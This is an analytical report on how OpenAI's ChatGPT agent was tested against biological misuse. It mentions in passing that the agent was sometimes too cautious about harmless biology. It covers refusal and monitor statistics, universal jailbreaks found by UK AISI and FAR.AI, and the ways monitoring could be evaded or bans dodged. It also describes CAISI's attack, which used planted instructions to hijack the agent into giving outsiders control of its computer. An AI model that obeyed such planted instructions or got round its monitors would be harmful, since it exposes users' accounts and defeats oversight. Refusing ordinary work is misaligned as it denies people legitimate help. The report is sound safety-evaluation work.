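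| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Difficult prompts from red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 0.879 safe responses |
| Trained refusal | Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 0.969 safe responses |
| Topic classifier | A sample representing ordinary traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Jailbreaks an earlier version had missed, and borderline dual-use cases | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

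The agent's training was clearly better than that of o4-mini, OpenAI's comparison model, which scored 0.779 on the red teamers' prompts and 0.905 on the prompts resembling real traffic. But o4-mini was a smaller model, and o3 would have been a more natural choice. The GPT-5 system card, published three weeks later, gave o3's scores as 0.829 and 0.899. The agent therefore gave unsafe responses to 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts, compared with 17.1% for o3, and to 3.1% of the other set, compared with 10.1%.

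The classifier's low precision did little harm. About a quarter of what it flagged had nothing to do with biology, but a false alarm only meant that the reasoning monitor also had to check the content.

False alarms from the reasoning monitor did more harm because they could block a legitimate answer. In OpenAI's test, about 35% of the content it flagged was acceptable. The test contained many borderline cases, so the monitor would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary questions. Even so, most of the people it blocked in practice could be innocent, because so few users want to build a weapon. For example, if one biology conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, and the monitor caught 83.8% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, more than nine in ten of the blocked conversations would be harmless.

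OpenAI deliberately accepted this drawback, setting both systems to catch as much dangerous content as possible. It also planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking help with weapons.

### What the scores imply together

A rough calculation shows how the layers might work in combination. Suppose someone sends the agent 1,000 prompts as difficult as those from the red teamers:

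1. The model gives a safe response to 879 of them and an unsafe response to 121.
2. The classifier recognises about 116 of the unsafe responses as biology and misses about 5.
3. The reasoning monitor blocks about 97 of those 116 and misses about 19.

About 24 unsafe responses would reach the user, or 2.4% of the prompts (0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838)). For prompts as difficult as those in the set resembling real traffic, the rate would be about 0.6%.

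The calculation assumes that each layer would do as well on these responses as it did in its own test, but the tests used very different material. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor partly on jailbreaks that had got past its predecessor, so it might catch more than 83.8% of ordinary dangerous content. OpenAI tested the classifier on examples from ordinary traffic, where few people disguise what they are asking about, so it might miss more when someone tries to hide the subject. OpenAI also used automatically generated labels for the classifier test, and some of them may have been wrong.

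The model and the monitors may also fail on the same prompts, since a prompt that disguises its purpose well enough to get past one might get past the other. The share of prompts that succeed could be anywhere from zero, if the monitors catch every unsafe response, to 12.1%, if they miss them all. The true figure can't be determined from the published scores.

Later evidence suggests that the monitors could do better than 83.8% against attacks aimed mainly at the model. OpenAI used the same monitoring models for GPT-5. Participants on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts to jailbreak GPT-5 and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples covering all six types of jailbreak they had found. The monitor would have blocked 58, and OpenAI judged the other two to be marking errors. This is weaker evidence about attackers who also design a jailbreak to fool the monitor,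 as UK AISI did.

If the 2.4% figure is accurate, attackers would get one unsafe answer through for about every 42 prompts. The chance that someone could build a weapon is a different matter, because that would take many correct answers to related questions, along with materials and laboratory skill. Attackers can try again, but the monitors would block about four unsafe answers for each one they missed. Each block gives OpenAI a chance to notice the account, so the value of the automated layers depends partly on how well the bans work.

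### The biosafety experts

The 16 biosafety experts from OpenAI's Red Teaming Network had all taken part in earlier biological red teaming. They attacked a version of ChatGPT agent that already had its safety training and early versions of the monitors.

Each tester chose a marking scheme that listed specific dangerous content from OpenAI's threat model and tried to get the agent to produce as much of it as possible. The agent used tools in every conversation. Testers submitted a conversation, or a set of conversations, for scoring when they believed it was unsafe as a whole.

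The testers made 179 submissions. They considered 110 unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a closer look. Those 69 included 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about harmless biology. Sixteen of the 179 submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk.

The 16 high-scoring submissions made up about 9% of the total, but this was not the agent's failure rate. Testers submitted only what they thought was worth reporting, and OpenAI did not publish the number of failed attempts. The campaign mainly aimed to find universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI did not report whether testers found any.

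Before release, OpenAI either patched each of the 16 cases or decided on review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many fell into each group. The patched cases show that the safeguards had faults, while the allowed ones are harder to interpret because the marking scheme had rated them as risky. Either the scheme or the policy was wrong, or the two measured different things.

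The difference between 110 and 16 may be because the testers were too quick to call general information unsafe, or because OpenAI's thresholds were too high. OpenAI acknowledged that experts disagree about where to draw the line in dual-use biology and that some high-risk content might get through as a result. It considered this risk acceptable because its policy was more likely to block too much than too little.

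### FAR.AI's tests

In 40 hours of testing, FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resilient to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

FAR.AI also warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made the monitoring a potential single point of failure. Several layers help less if one of them provides most of the protection. In the calculation above, trained refusal alone lets through 121 of 1,000 difficult prompts, and the monitors remove about 97 of those. An attacker who could reliably evade the monitors would also set off fewer alarms and so be less likely to be banned.

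FAR.AI still thought monitoring the reasoning was better than monitoring only the final answer, because the reasoning can show how the model interpreted the user's intent. An answer about growing cells may look harmless until the reasoning shows that the model connected it to a request about a pathogen.

The agent's results come from OpenAI's summary, and the GPT-5 tests show why a tester's account is also useful. After 80 hours of testing, FAR.AI found a possible way around GPT-5's monitoring. OpenAI reported that this method seriously reduced the quality of the answers, and that FAR.AI found no attack that both evaded all the layers and produced good answers. FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), says the team managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI fixed the problem before release.

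The two accounts may describe the same attack, since an attack could bypass every real-time safeguard and still produce poor answers or lead to a ban later. But OpenAI's account is more reassuring than FAR.AI's. The newsletter says GPT-5's safeguards were stronger than o3's, which supports OpenAI's claim of progress.

### UK AISI's seven universal jailbreaks

UK AISI produced the most serious findings, including seven universal jailbreaks. It tested the system in four rounds, and in each round OpenAI patched the weaknesses UK AISI found. The first tests targeted o3, but all seven jailbreaks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing.

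UK AISI's inside access gave it advantages over an ordinary attacker. Its testers could read the monitors' reasoning to see why something had been blocked or allowed. They could also test parts of the system separately, because OpenAI switched off some safeguards on request. Account bans were disabled, so the testers could continue after attempts that might have gotten an ordinary user banned.

This access made the testing much more efficient but the results harder to interpret. An outsider might have needed months to find some of the seven jailbreaks, or might never have found them. However, the tests lasted only a few months and involved one team, while a public product faces many attackers for as long as it is available. Bans were also switched off, so the tests could not show whether OpenAI would have stopped the testers before they succeeded.

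The work continued until GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings and more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies or retrained its classifiers. UK AISI also found gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful content avoid moderation entirely. Tests of the model or monitor alone would probably have missed these gaps.

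According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. UK AISI expected that OpenAI's monitoring would probably flag an attacker who tried to develop one, and that this would eventually lead to a ban.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that biological safeguards are getting harder to get past, though it doesn't name ChatGPT agent. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

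The report gives less reason to think that any safeguards can keep out a skilled attacker. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Seven hours is a large improvement on 10 minutes, but still only about one working day for an expert.

OpenAI did not publish separate results for CAISI's pre-release tests of the biological safeguards.

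### The enforcement test

OpenAI used the red teaming to test its process for banning users. For two days, it sent the testers' traffic through the same automated and human review it used for customers. The system placed every tester active during that time in the queue for high-risk cases, and OpenAI's staff reviewed and banned their accounts.

This shows that the process could work from detection to ban, which a score for the monitor alone could not. But the red teamers should have been easy to catch, because their job was to ask for as much dangerous content as possible and they had no reason to hide it. A real attacker could ask fewer questions, mix them with ordinary work or spread them across several accounts.

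OpenAI did not say how many testers were active. Even if all 16 biosafety experts were, a process that missed 17% of such users would have about a 5% chance of catching all 16. OpenAI also did not report how quickly it banned the testers or how many legitimate biologists it would have banned under the same rules.

### Why OpenAI thought the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI did not claim that the safeguards were unbreakable. It acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but considered the risk "sufficiently minimized", the standard its Preparedness Framework requires. Its argument had four parts:

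- Causing severe harm would take weeks or months of questions, so an attacker would need a jailbreak that worked reliably across many requests.
- Such a jailbreak would be hard to find.
- Users who tried to get dangerous biological content might lose their accounts or be reported to law enforcement.
- If a jailbreak became public, OpenAI expected to learn of it and fix it quickly. It monitored social media and its own traffic, and OpenAI (2025) offered a reward for a universal jailbreak of the agent.

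The time an attacker needs is the strongest part of this argument because even weak detection becomes effective when it has many chances to work. If OpenAI had only a 5% chance of catching an attacker on any given day, it would catch about 95% of attackers within 60 days. But an attack that hides its purpose from the monitor may do so every day, in which case 60 days of use would be little more likely to expose the attacker than one day would.

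OpenAI listed several other remaining risks. Users could ask for a little more detail each time or combine harmless-looking answers from separate sessions. OpenAI considered this risk low because novices had gained little from the agent in a separate study. Dangerous information could also appear briefly in the running commentary on the agent's work, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought such fragments were unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm, but it published no test of this.

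The trusted access programme created another risk. Its customers would get detailed dual-use answers, so a careless or dishonest customer, or someone who stole a customer's login, could obtain information that the safeguards withheld from everyone else. OpenAI relied on vetting and on customers' own security to prevent this.

### Could a banned user come back?

A ban works only if the banned user can't easily return. OpenAI said it had measures to recognise one person using several accounts, and its threat model included repeat offenders and stolen accounts. But it published no test of these measures, and the red teamers it banned were not trying to regain access.

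UK AISI observed that developing a jailbreak set off many warnings, but this is only partly reassuring. An attacker could develop the jailbreak on accounts they were willing to lose, then use the finished version on a new account, where it would set off fewer warnings. Someone who got a working jailbreak from another person would not need to develop one. OpenAI could reduce this risk by finding shared jailbreaks quickly, but a small group could keep one private.

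The product's ordinary limits offered some protection that OpenAI did not include in its argument. Only subscribers could use the agent, so each new account cost money and usually required payment details. In the Gray Swan campaign against GPT-5, participants needed about 100 attempts for each good jailbreak report. At that rate, a Plus subscriber with 40 messages a month would need more than two months for one success, though they could buy extra messages. These limits would discourage a casual attacker much more than a well-funded one.

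### What if someone stole the model?

All of these safeguards except trained refusal run on OpenAI's computers. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model without a classifier, a monitor or any risk of a ban. UK AISI notes that attackers who have a model's weights can also cheaply remove its trained refusals. The helpful-only version would be an even more convenient target because it has no refusals to remove.

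OpenAI recognised the danger, and one of the claims its safeguards had to support was that the helpful-only model was protected. But its system card had only a short section on security, which listed general measures, such as restricting access and monitoring data leaving the company's systems, and named the internal teams responsible. The section did not specify which attackers these measures could stop or report any test of them. OpenAI repeated almost the same text for GPT-5.

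Without giving details that would help a thief, OpenAI could have said whether it expected to withstand criminal gangs, corporate spies or governments. The AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares four companies on this point. It criticises OpenAI for saying nothing substantive about security, whereas Anthropic had at least said it was protected against attackers including organised criminals and corporate spies.

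The post uses a security scale that runs up to SL5, the level its author considers necessary against governments. The author, an outsider, guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2, and OpenAI published nothing that would allow a better estimate. The author argued that SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals might steal a model and publish it.

The post's assessment of the safeguards against users was more positive. It said OpenAI had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that the safeguards were robust, but not a complete argument that they made the system safe. Google DeepMind had published almost no information about its safeguards, and the post described xAI's claims as dubious.

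### How hard is the next jailbreak to find?

OpenAI's argument depends most on its claim that new universal jailbreaks would be difficult to discover. The seven patches don't establish this, because they show only that seven known attacks no longer work, and an unknown number of others could remain.

OpenAI published only the total number of jailbreaks UK AISI found, but the number found in each round would be better evidence of how many remained. If UK AISI had found four in the first round, two in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth, OpenAI would have good reason to think that few easy ones were left. Finding most of them in the last round would suggest that many were. OpenAI also didn't say whether FAR.AI, UK AISI and the biosafety experts had found the same weaknesses. Substantial overlap would probably mean that fewer were left to discover.

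The attack on GPT-5 shows that there were still new attacks to find. OpenAI was still patching this one when it published the GPT-5 system card. It again argued that anyone developing the attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. The attack might not have worked on ChatGPT agent, which was a different model, but the two products used the same monitors, and UK AISI's earlier attacks on o3 had also worked on the agent.

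OpenAI gave more detail about the effort behind its GPT-5 tests than it did for ChatGPT agent. In one GPT-5 campaign, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or one every 8.2 hours. Only three of the 46 produced information specific enough to be useful for a weapon, and OpenAI said the monitor would have blocked all three. The closest comparison for ChatGPT agent is FAR.AI's testing, which found three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, or about one every 13 hours.

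By 2026, FAR.AI was measuring this effort in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an automated toolkit that combines known techniques into new attacks. A model's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. FAR.AI found none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000.

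This is a much better measure of resistance than a count of patched faults, and it suggests that OpenAI's later safeguards were hard to break with known methods. But FAR.AI calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The estimate is for an attacker who puts in little effort, and a skilled attacker who learned from each failure could probably do better. FAR.AI did not include ChatGPT agent, so there is no comparable figure for 2025.

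An attacker could instead turn to a competitor's model at little cost. In the same tests, FAR.AI found that $58 was enough to develop an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that produced harmful information in every field it tested.

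## Did the agent help novices in OpenAI's study?

OpenAI found no clear sign that ChatGPT agent helped people without biology training answer questions about making biological weapons. Average scores were 5.8 percentage points higher with the agent on one quiz and 0.9 points lower on another. These results make a very large benefit unlikely but are compatible with a moderate one. OpenAI tested the product with its safeguards switched on, so the results are weak evidence of how much the underlying model could have helped.

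### The two quizzes

OpenAI ran the study in two waves. It first tested the method on experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety. A vendor then recruited the "novices", contractors trained in scientific or technical fields other than biology. OpenAI did not say whether its published averages include both waves.

Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes. For the first, they could use search engines and other ordinary resources but no AI model. For the second, they also had a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. One quiz was about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other was about anthrax, a bacterial disease. Each required 10 to 15 long answers, and graders gave partial credit for answers that were specific and complete.

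The table shows OpenAI's average scores with 95% confidence intervals. The effect sizes in the last column are rough estimates based on those numbers, not OpenAI's own figures.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference | Estimated effect size (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points | 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.68) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points | −0.03 (−0.48 to 0.41) |

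The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. A six-point gain is a much larger effect if almost everyone scores within a few points of the average than if scores range from 10% to 90%.

OpenAI did not publish the standard deviations, but they can be calculated from its 95% intervals, which extend about 1.96 × SD/√*n* on either side of the average, where *n* is the number of people. On the abrin quiz, the standard deviation was about 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 with it, or 22.7 when pooled. Dividing the 5.8-point difference by 22.7 gives an effect size of 0.26.

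### What the statistical test could show

OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than *d* = 0.6, which it called a large effect. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On the abrin quiz, 0.6 corresponds to about 14 percentage points.

If the true effect were exactly 0.6, chance alone would produce a result at least as high as the observed one 95% of the time for abrin (*p* = 0.95) and 99% of the time for anthrax (*p* = 0.99). OpenAI therefore had no evidence that the effect was larger than 0.6, and it concluded that the agent had not had a large effect.

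The *p*-values are high enough to support OpenAI's conclusion. If the true effect had been 0.6, scores as low as the observed ones would have occurred only about 5% of the time for abrin and 1% for anthrax. This is good evidence against a large effect on the anthrax quiz and borderline evidence on the abrin quiz. Failing to show a large effect would not be enough on its own to show that the effect is small, because a study of five people would probably have failed this test too, however useful the agent was.

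This result is not evidence that the agent had no effect. OpenAI did not report the more usual test of whether chance alone could explain the difference. For the abrin quiz, the published figures give a *p*-value of about 0.2, so the study can't confirm a benefit either. The true difference on that quiz could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15.

OpenAI said it had designed the study to detect an effect of 0.6. With groups of this size, an ordinary comparison against zero would usually detect an effect that large. But in its published test, OpenAI checked whether the effect was greater than 0.6, which is much harder to show. If the agent's true effect had been exactly 0.6, this test would have given a significant result only about 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the agent would have needed to raise the average abrin score by about 26 points,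 from 45% to 71%. Even a comparison against zero would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a smaller but still worrying effect, such as 0.3.

Averages may also hide help that only some people received. On the abrin quiz, scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it. If scores followed a bell curve, about 3% of people without the agent and 24% of people with it would have scored above 70%. The same calculation for the anthrax quiz gives 11% without the agent and 12% with it, so the abrin difference may be a coincidence. But a developer worried about one dangerous user needs to know how well the best participants did, and OpenAI published only averages.

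### Order, missing people and time

Because everyone used the agent on their second quiz, its effect is mixed up with the effect of having already taken one quiz. Participants might have improved because they had learned what kind of answer earned points, or done worse because they were tired after an hour of difficult questions.

Judging by the group sizes, OpenAI seems to have swapped the topics, with 38 people taking the abrin quiz unaided and then the anthrax quiz with the agent, and 48 doing the reverse. If so, averaging the two groups' score changes cancels out any difference in difficulty between the quizzes or in ability between the groups. The average is a gain of about 2.5 points, which combines the effect of having the agent with the effect of going second. The agent itself would have added about 7.5 points if tiredness lowered second-quiz scores by 5, but would have lowered scores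 by about 2.5 if practice raised them by 5. OpenAI could have separated these effects by having half the participants use the agent first.

OpenAI could also have compared each person's two scores directly, which usually gives a more precise result because people differ so much in ability. It did not say whether it assigned people to the two groups at random.

Only 33 of the 38 people who apparently started in the agent group have a score for the anthrax quiz. OpenAI did not explain the five missing scores. If all five had been zero, the average would have fallen from 36.9% to 32%, and if all five had been 100%, it would have risen to 45%. These are extreme cases, but the missing scores could have turned a tiny loss into a larger loss or a moderate gain.

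The time limit may have mattered more than any of this. With 10 to 15 questions in an hour, participants had four to six minutes for each, but the agent usually took five to thirty minutes per task. They would have had to combine several questions in one request or answer some without waiting for the agent. SecureBio had found the agent's clearest advantage over o3 in long literature searches, and the quiz left little time for those, though a real attacker would have far longer.

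### A test of the safeguards

The novices used the product with its safeguards on, and OpenAI classified the study as a test of those safeguards rather than of capability. This was a sensible way to measure what an ordinary subscriber could get from the agent. But a low score could mean that the model did not know the answer, the model refused to give it, the monitor blocked it, or the novice did not ask the right question. OpenAI did not publish how often the agent refused.

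A third group with the helpful-only model would have helped distinguish these explanations. If that group had scored 80% while people with the ordinary product scored 50%, OpenAI would have had strong evidence that its safeguards worked and that the model was dangerous without them. If both groups had scored 50%, the model would have looked less useful to novices. Without this comparison, the study leaves open whether the agent met the High threshold and what a novice could do after finding a jailbreak.

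OpenAI first described the study cautiously, as "some additional reassurance" from an imperfect imitation of real conditions. Later in the system card, it relied on the study more heavily, judging the risk from many small requests to be low because novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". That claim is stronger than the statistics support, since OpenAI had only found evidence against a large effect. An hour-long quiz is also weak evidence about someone who spreads their questions over many sessions.

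It is hard to judge danger from the scores, partly because written answers don't measure laboratory skill. Novices with only a search engine already earned about 40% of the available points, but someone who knows 40% of a procedure may be no closer to completing it than someone who knows none. A few extra points could still matter a great deal if they covered the step that people usually get wrong.

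### What novices did with more time

A later study of computer-based tasks found a much larger benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some could use several large language models (LLMs), including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others had only the internet. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

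On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without them, while experts without AI averaged about 22%. The models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where people with only the internet scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%. Both groups had received the key research paper for that task. Zhang and colleagues suggest this removed the need to search for it, which fits SecureBio's finding about literature searches.

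The study had weaknesses. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between the two conditions, and 47 others did the programming tasks. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards, but this doesn't show that the safeguards never stopped them. Many of the questions were also about general laboratory problems that a model might reasonably answer.

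Zhang and colleagues' result may differ from OpenAI's for several reasons. Their participants had more time, several models to compare and questions that were less obviously about weapons. They also had more room to improve, because the internet-only group scored so low.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice helped novices do physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They included measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

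An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

That measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded, and the 95% interval for the LLM group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

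Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to succeed with the internet and 40.4% with LLMs. Far fewer did, and at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the LLM group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with LLMs also succeeded at this about six days sooner on average. The LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the four main tasks. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the LLM group's estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the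 main comparison.

The trial improves on OpenAI's study by using random assignment, giving people up to 156 hours and measuring what they did instead of what they wrote. The developers' safety classifiers were also off, so the models were closer to their full ability. But the participants did not use ChatGPT agent. Their OpenAI models were o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-4 series, with GPT-5 added in August.

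The trial also left out parts of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. They also may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Even after four hours of training, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

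### Was it the hands or the advice?

The novices in the trial may have failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing laboratory work. A reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the failure to the models. It examined conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting the physical work.

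In the original analysis, 56 people in the LLM group had requested the correct materials, but many of them had also requested incorrect ones and later used those. Only 29 made their final attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41%, although the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable in the laboratory.

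Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They expect a new trial could find a larger benefit. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model.

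Hong and colleagues' trial is the most recent randomised laboratory study discussed in a September 2026 review in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares. They conclude that AI helps more with digital tasks than with physical ones, but warn against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study.

Such trials take a long time, which helps explain why OpenAI relied on a short quiz. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial wrote that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running. The researcher proposed running trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests of each model,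 and tightening safeguards if a trial revealed a problem. This would work only for models that a developer can still control after release, as OpenAI could with ChatGPT agent.

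## What did testing after release find?

CAISI found a way to take control of the computer that ChatGPT agent worked on and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. The attack combined two software flaws with planted instructions and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI also offered outsiders money for biological jailbreaks, but it appears not to have published the results.

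### How CAISI took over the agent's computer

CAISI's team had expertise in both cybersecurity and AI agent security. Early access to ChatGPT agent helped the team learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the version that subscribers were using. OpenAI dates the collaboration to July 2025, so the attack on the released agent would have taken place within two weeks of its launch on 17 July.

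The attack developed in three steps:

1. CAISI found two new flaws in the product. OpenAI's other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker, and CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit them.
2. After more analysis, CAISI realised that it could get around those protections by hijacking the agent with planted instructions.
3. CAISI built a working demonstration that joined the hijack to the two flaws. It got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections and succeeded in about 50% of attempts.

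An attacker who succeeded could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The agent worked on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosted, so OpenAI's description does not suggest that the user's own laptop was at risk. But a session could include the user's email, bank account or work files.

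OpenAI did not say whether watch mode or user confirmations would have interrupted the attack. Confirmations depend on the model pausing for approval before it acts, so they would probably do little to stop someone operating the computer directly.

OpenAI said the attack required a sophisticated attacker and would have worked only "under certain circumstances", which it did not describe. CAISI's early access also gave it a head start over a criminal who had only a subscription. But CAISI needed at most a few weeks, and a criminal could have kept trying for as long as the product was available.

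CAISI's 50% figure is the only published estimate of how often an attack got past both the model and its safeguards. It can't be compared directly with the 33% from OpenAI's hardest test before release, because that test averaged over many attacks on the model alone, while CAISI refined a single attack until it worked. CAISI's result still shows that the extra safeguards did not reliably stop an attack designed to get past them.

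### Why one kind of testing was not enough

A conventional security test looks for flaws in software and ranks them by what an attacker could do with them. Such a test might have found both flaws, but it would probably have ranked them low, as CAISI did at first. A test of the model would have shown that planted instructions could mislead the agent, but the harm would have seemed limited to what the agent could normally do, such as filling in a form or sending a message. Someone had to combine the two results to see that a misled agent could give an outsider control of the computer.

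OpenAI has not published the details of the flaws, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has a flaw that only someone already using the computer can trigger. On an ordinary server, this might be a minor problem because outsiders don't have that access. But an agent is already using the computer, and it reads web pages that outsiders have written, so an outsider may be able to trigger the flaw through the agent.

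A company that adds an agent to existing software should therefore reassess flaws it has already dismissed. Dismissing them may have been correct at the time, but that depended on outsiders being unable to influence what happened inside the system.

CAISI also used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws. The agent had done about as well as o3 in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, but those tests measured only what it could do alone or with fixed hints. CAISI's experience suggests that the agent could still be useful to experts who chose the target, checked its work and recognised a promising lead. Attackers with the same skills could have got the same help by buying a subscription.

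OpenAI could fix this quickly partly because the agent ran on OpenAI's computers, so users did not have to install anything. The speed also suggests that OpenAI changed its software or filters, since retraining and retesting a model usually takes longer than a day. If so, the fix blocked this chain of attack but left the model about as easy to hijack as before, and another software flaw could have made a similar attack possible.

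CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that testers in the same government programme also found a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

### How much of this can be checked?

Almost everything known about the attack comes from OpenAI, which described it in a post on 12 September 2025. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the work as a success, and the post gives much more space to the benefits of collaboration than to the faults. It doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 50% figure, name the protections that failed, or say whether OpenAI checked if anyone had used the flaws against customers before the fix.

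CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thirteen days after OpenAI's post, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" and directed readers to the companies' own accounts, so OpenAI very probably did not misrepresent the basic facts. But NIST added no technical details, and neither NIST nor OpenAI appears to have published a report that would let other researchers judge how difficult the attack was.

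The press coverage is not independent confirmation either. CyberScoop based its description on OpenAI's post but changed one detail, reporting that OpenAI's engineers had considered the flaws unexploitable. In OpenAI's post, which is the better source on this point, CAISI made that judgement. CyberScoop's version would mean that OpenAI had known about a serious problem and dismissed it.

### The biological bug bounty

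OpenAI opened a bug bounty for biological jailbreaks on the day it launched the agent. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find faults and report them privately. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), contestants had to find one prompt that would get the agent to answer all ten biology and chemistry safety questions, starting from a new conversation. The first to succeed would receive $25,000.

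OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. The larger prize was for doing so with a single prompt, because OpenAI assumed in its safety case that an attacker would need a method that kept working over weeks or months. OpenAI could also pay smaller amounts for partial success.

The contest was open only to people OpenAI invited or approved. Applicants described their experience and submitted a 150-word plan. Testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the agent's release. Everyone had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the agent's answers, their findings and all communications.

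OpenAI appears to have published no results from testing after release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that a later round was meant to find any reproducible universal jailbreak that existed after release, so that OpenAI could fix it quickly. Neither the card nor OpenAI's announcements of the later rounds say whether anyone had won an earlier round.

The secrecy agreement prevents contestants from disclosing the results themselves. Perhaps nobody won, or perhaps someone did and OpenAI fixed the jailbreak. Even a report that nobody had won would mean little without the number of contestants and the time they spent. If fifty experienced people each failed after 20 hours, that would be good evidence that the safeguards were strong, while three people giving up after an afternoon would be almost no evidence.

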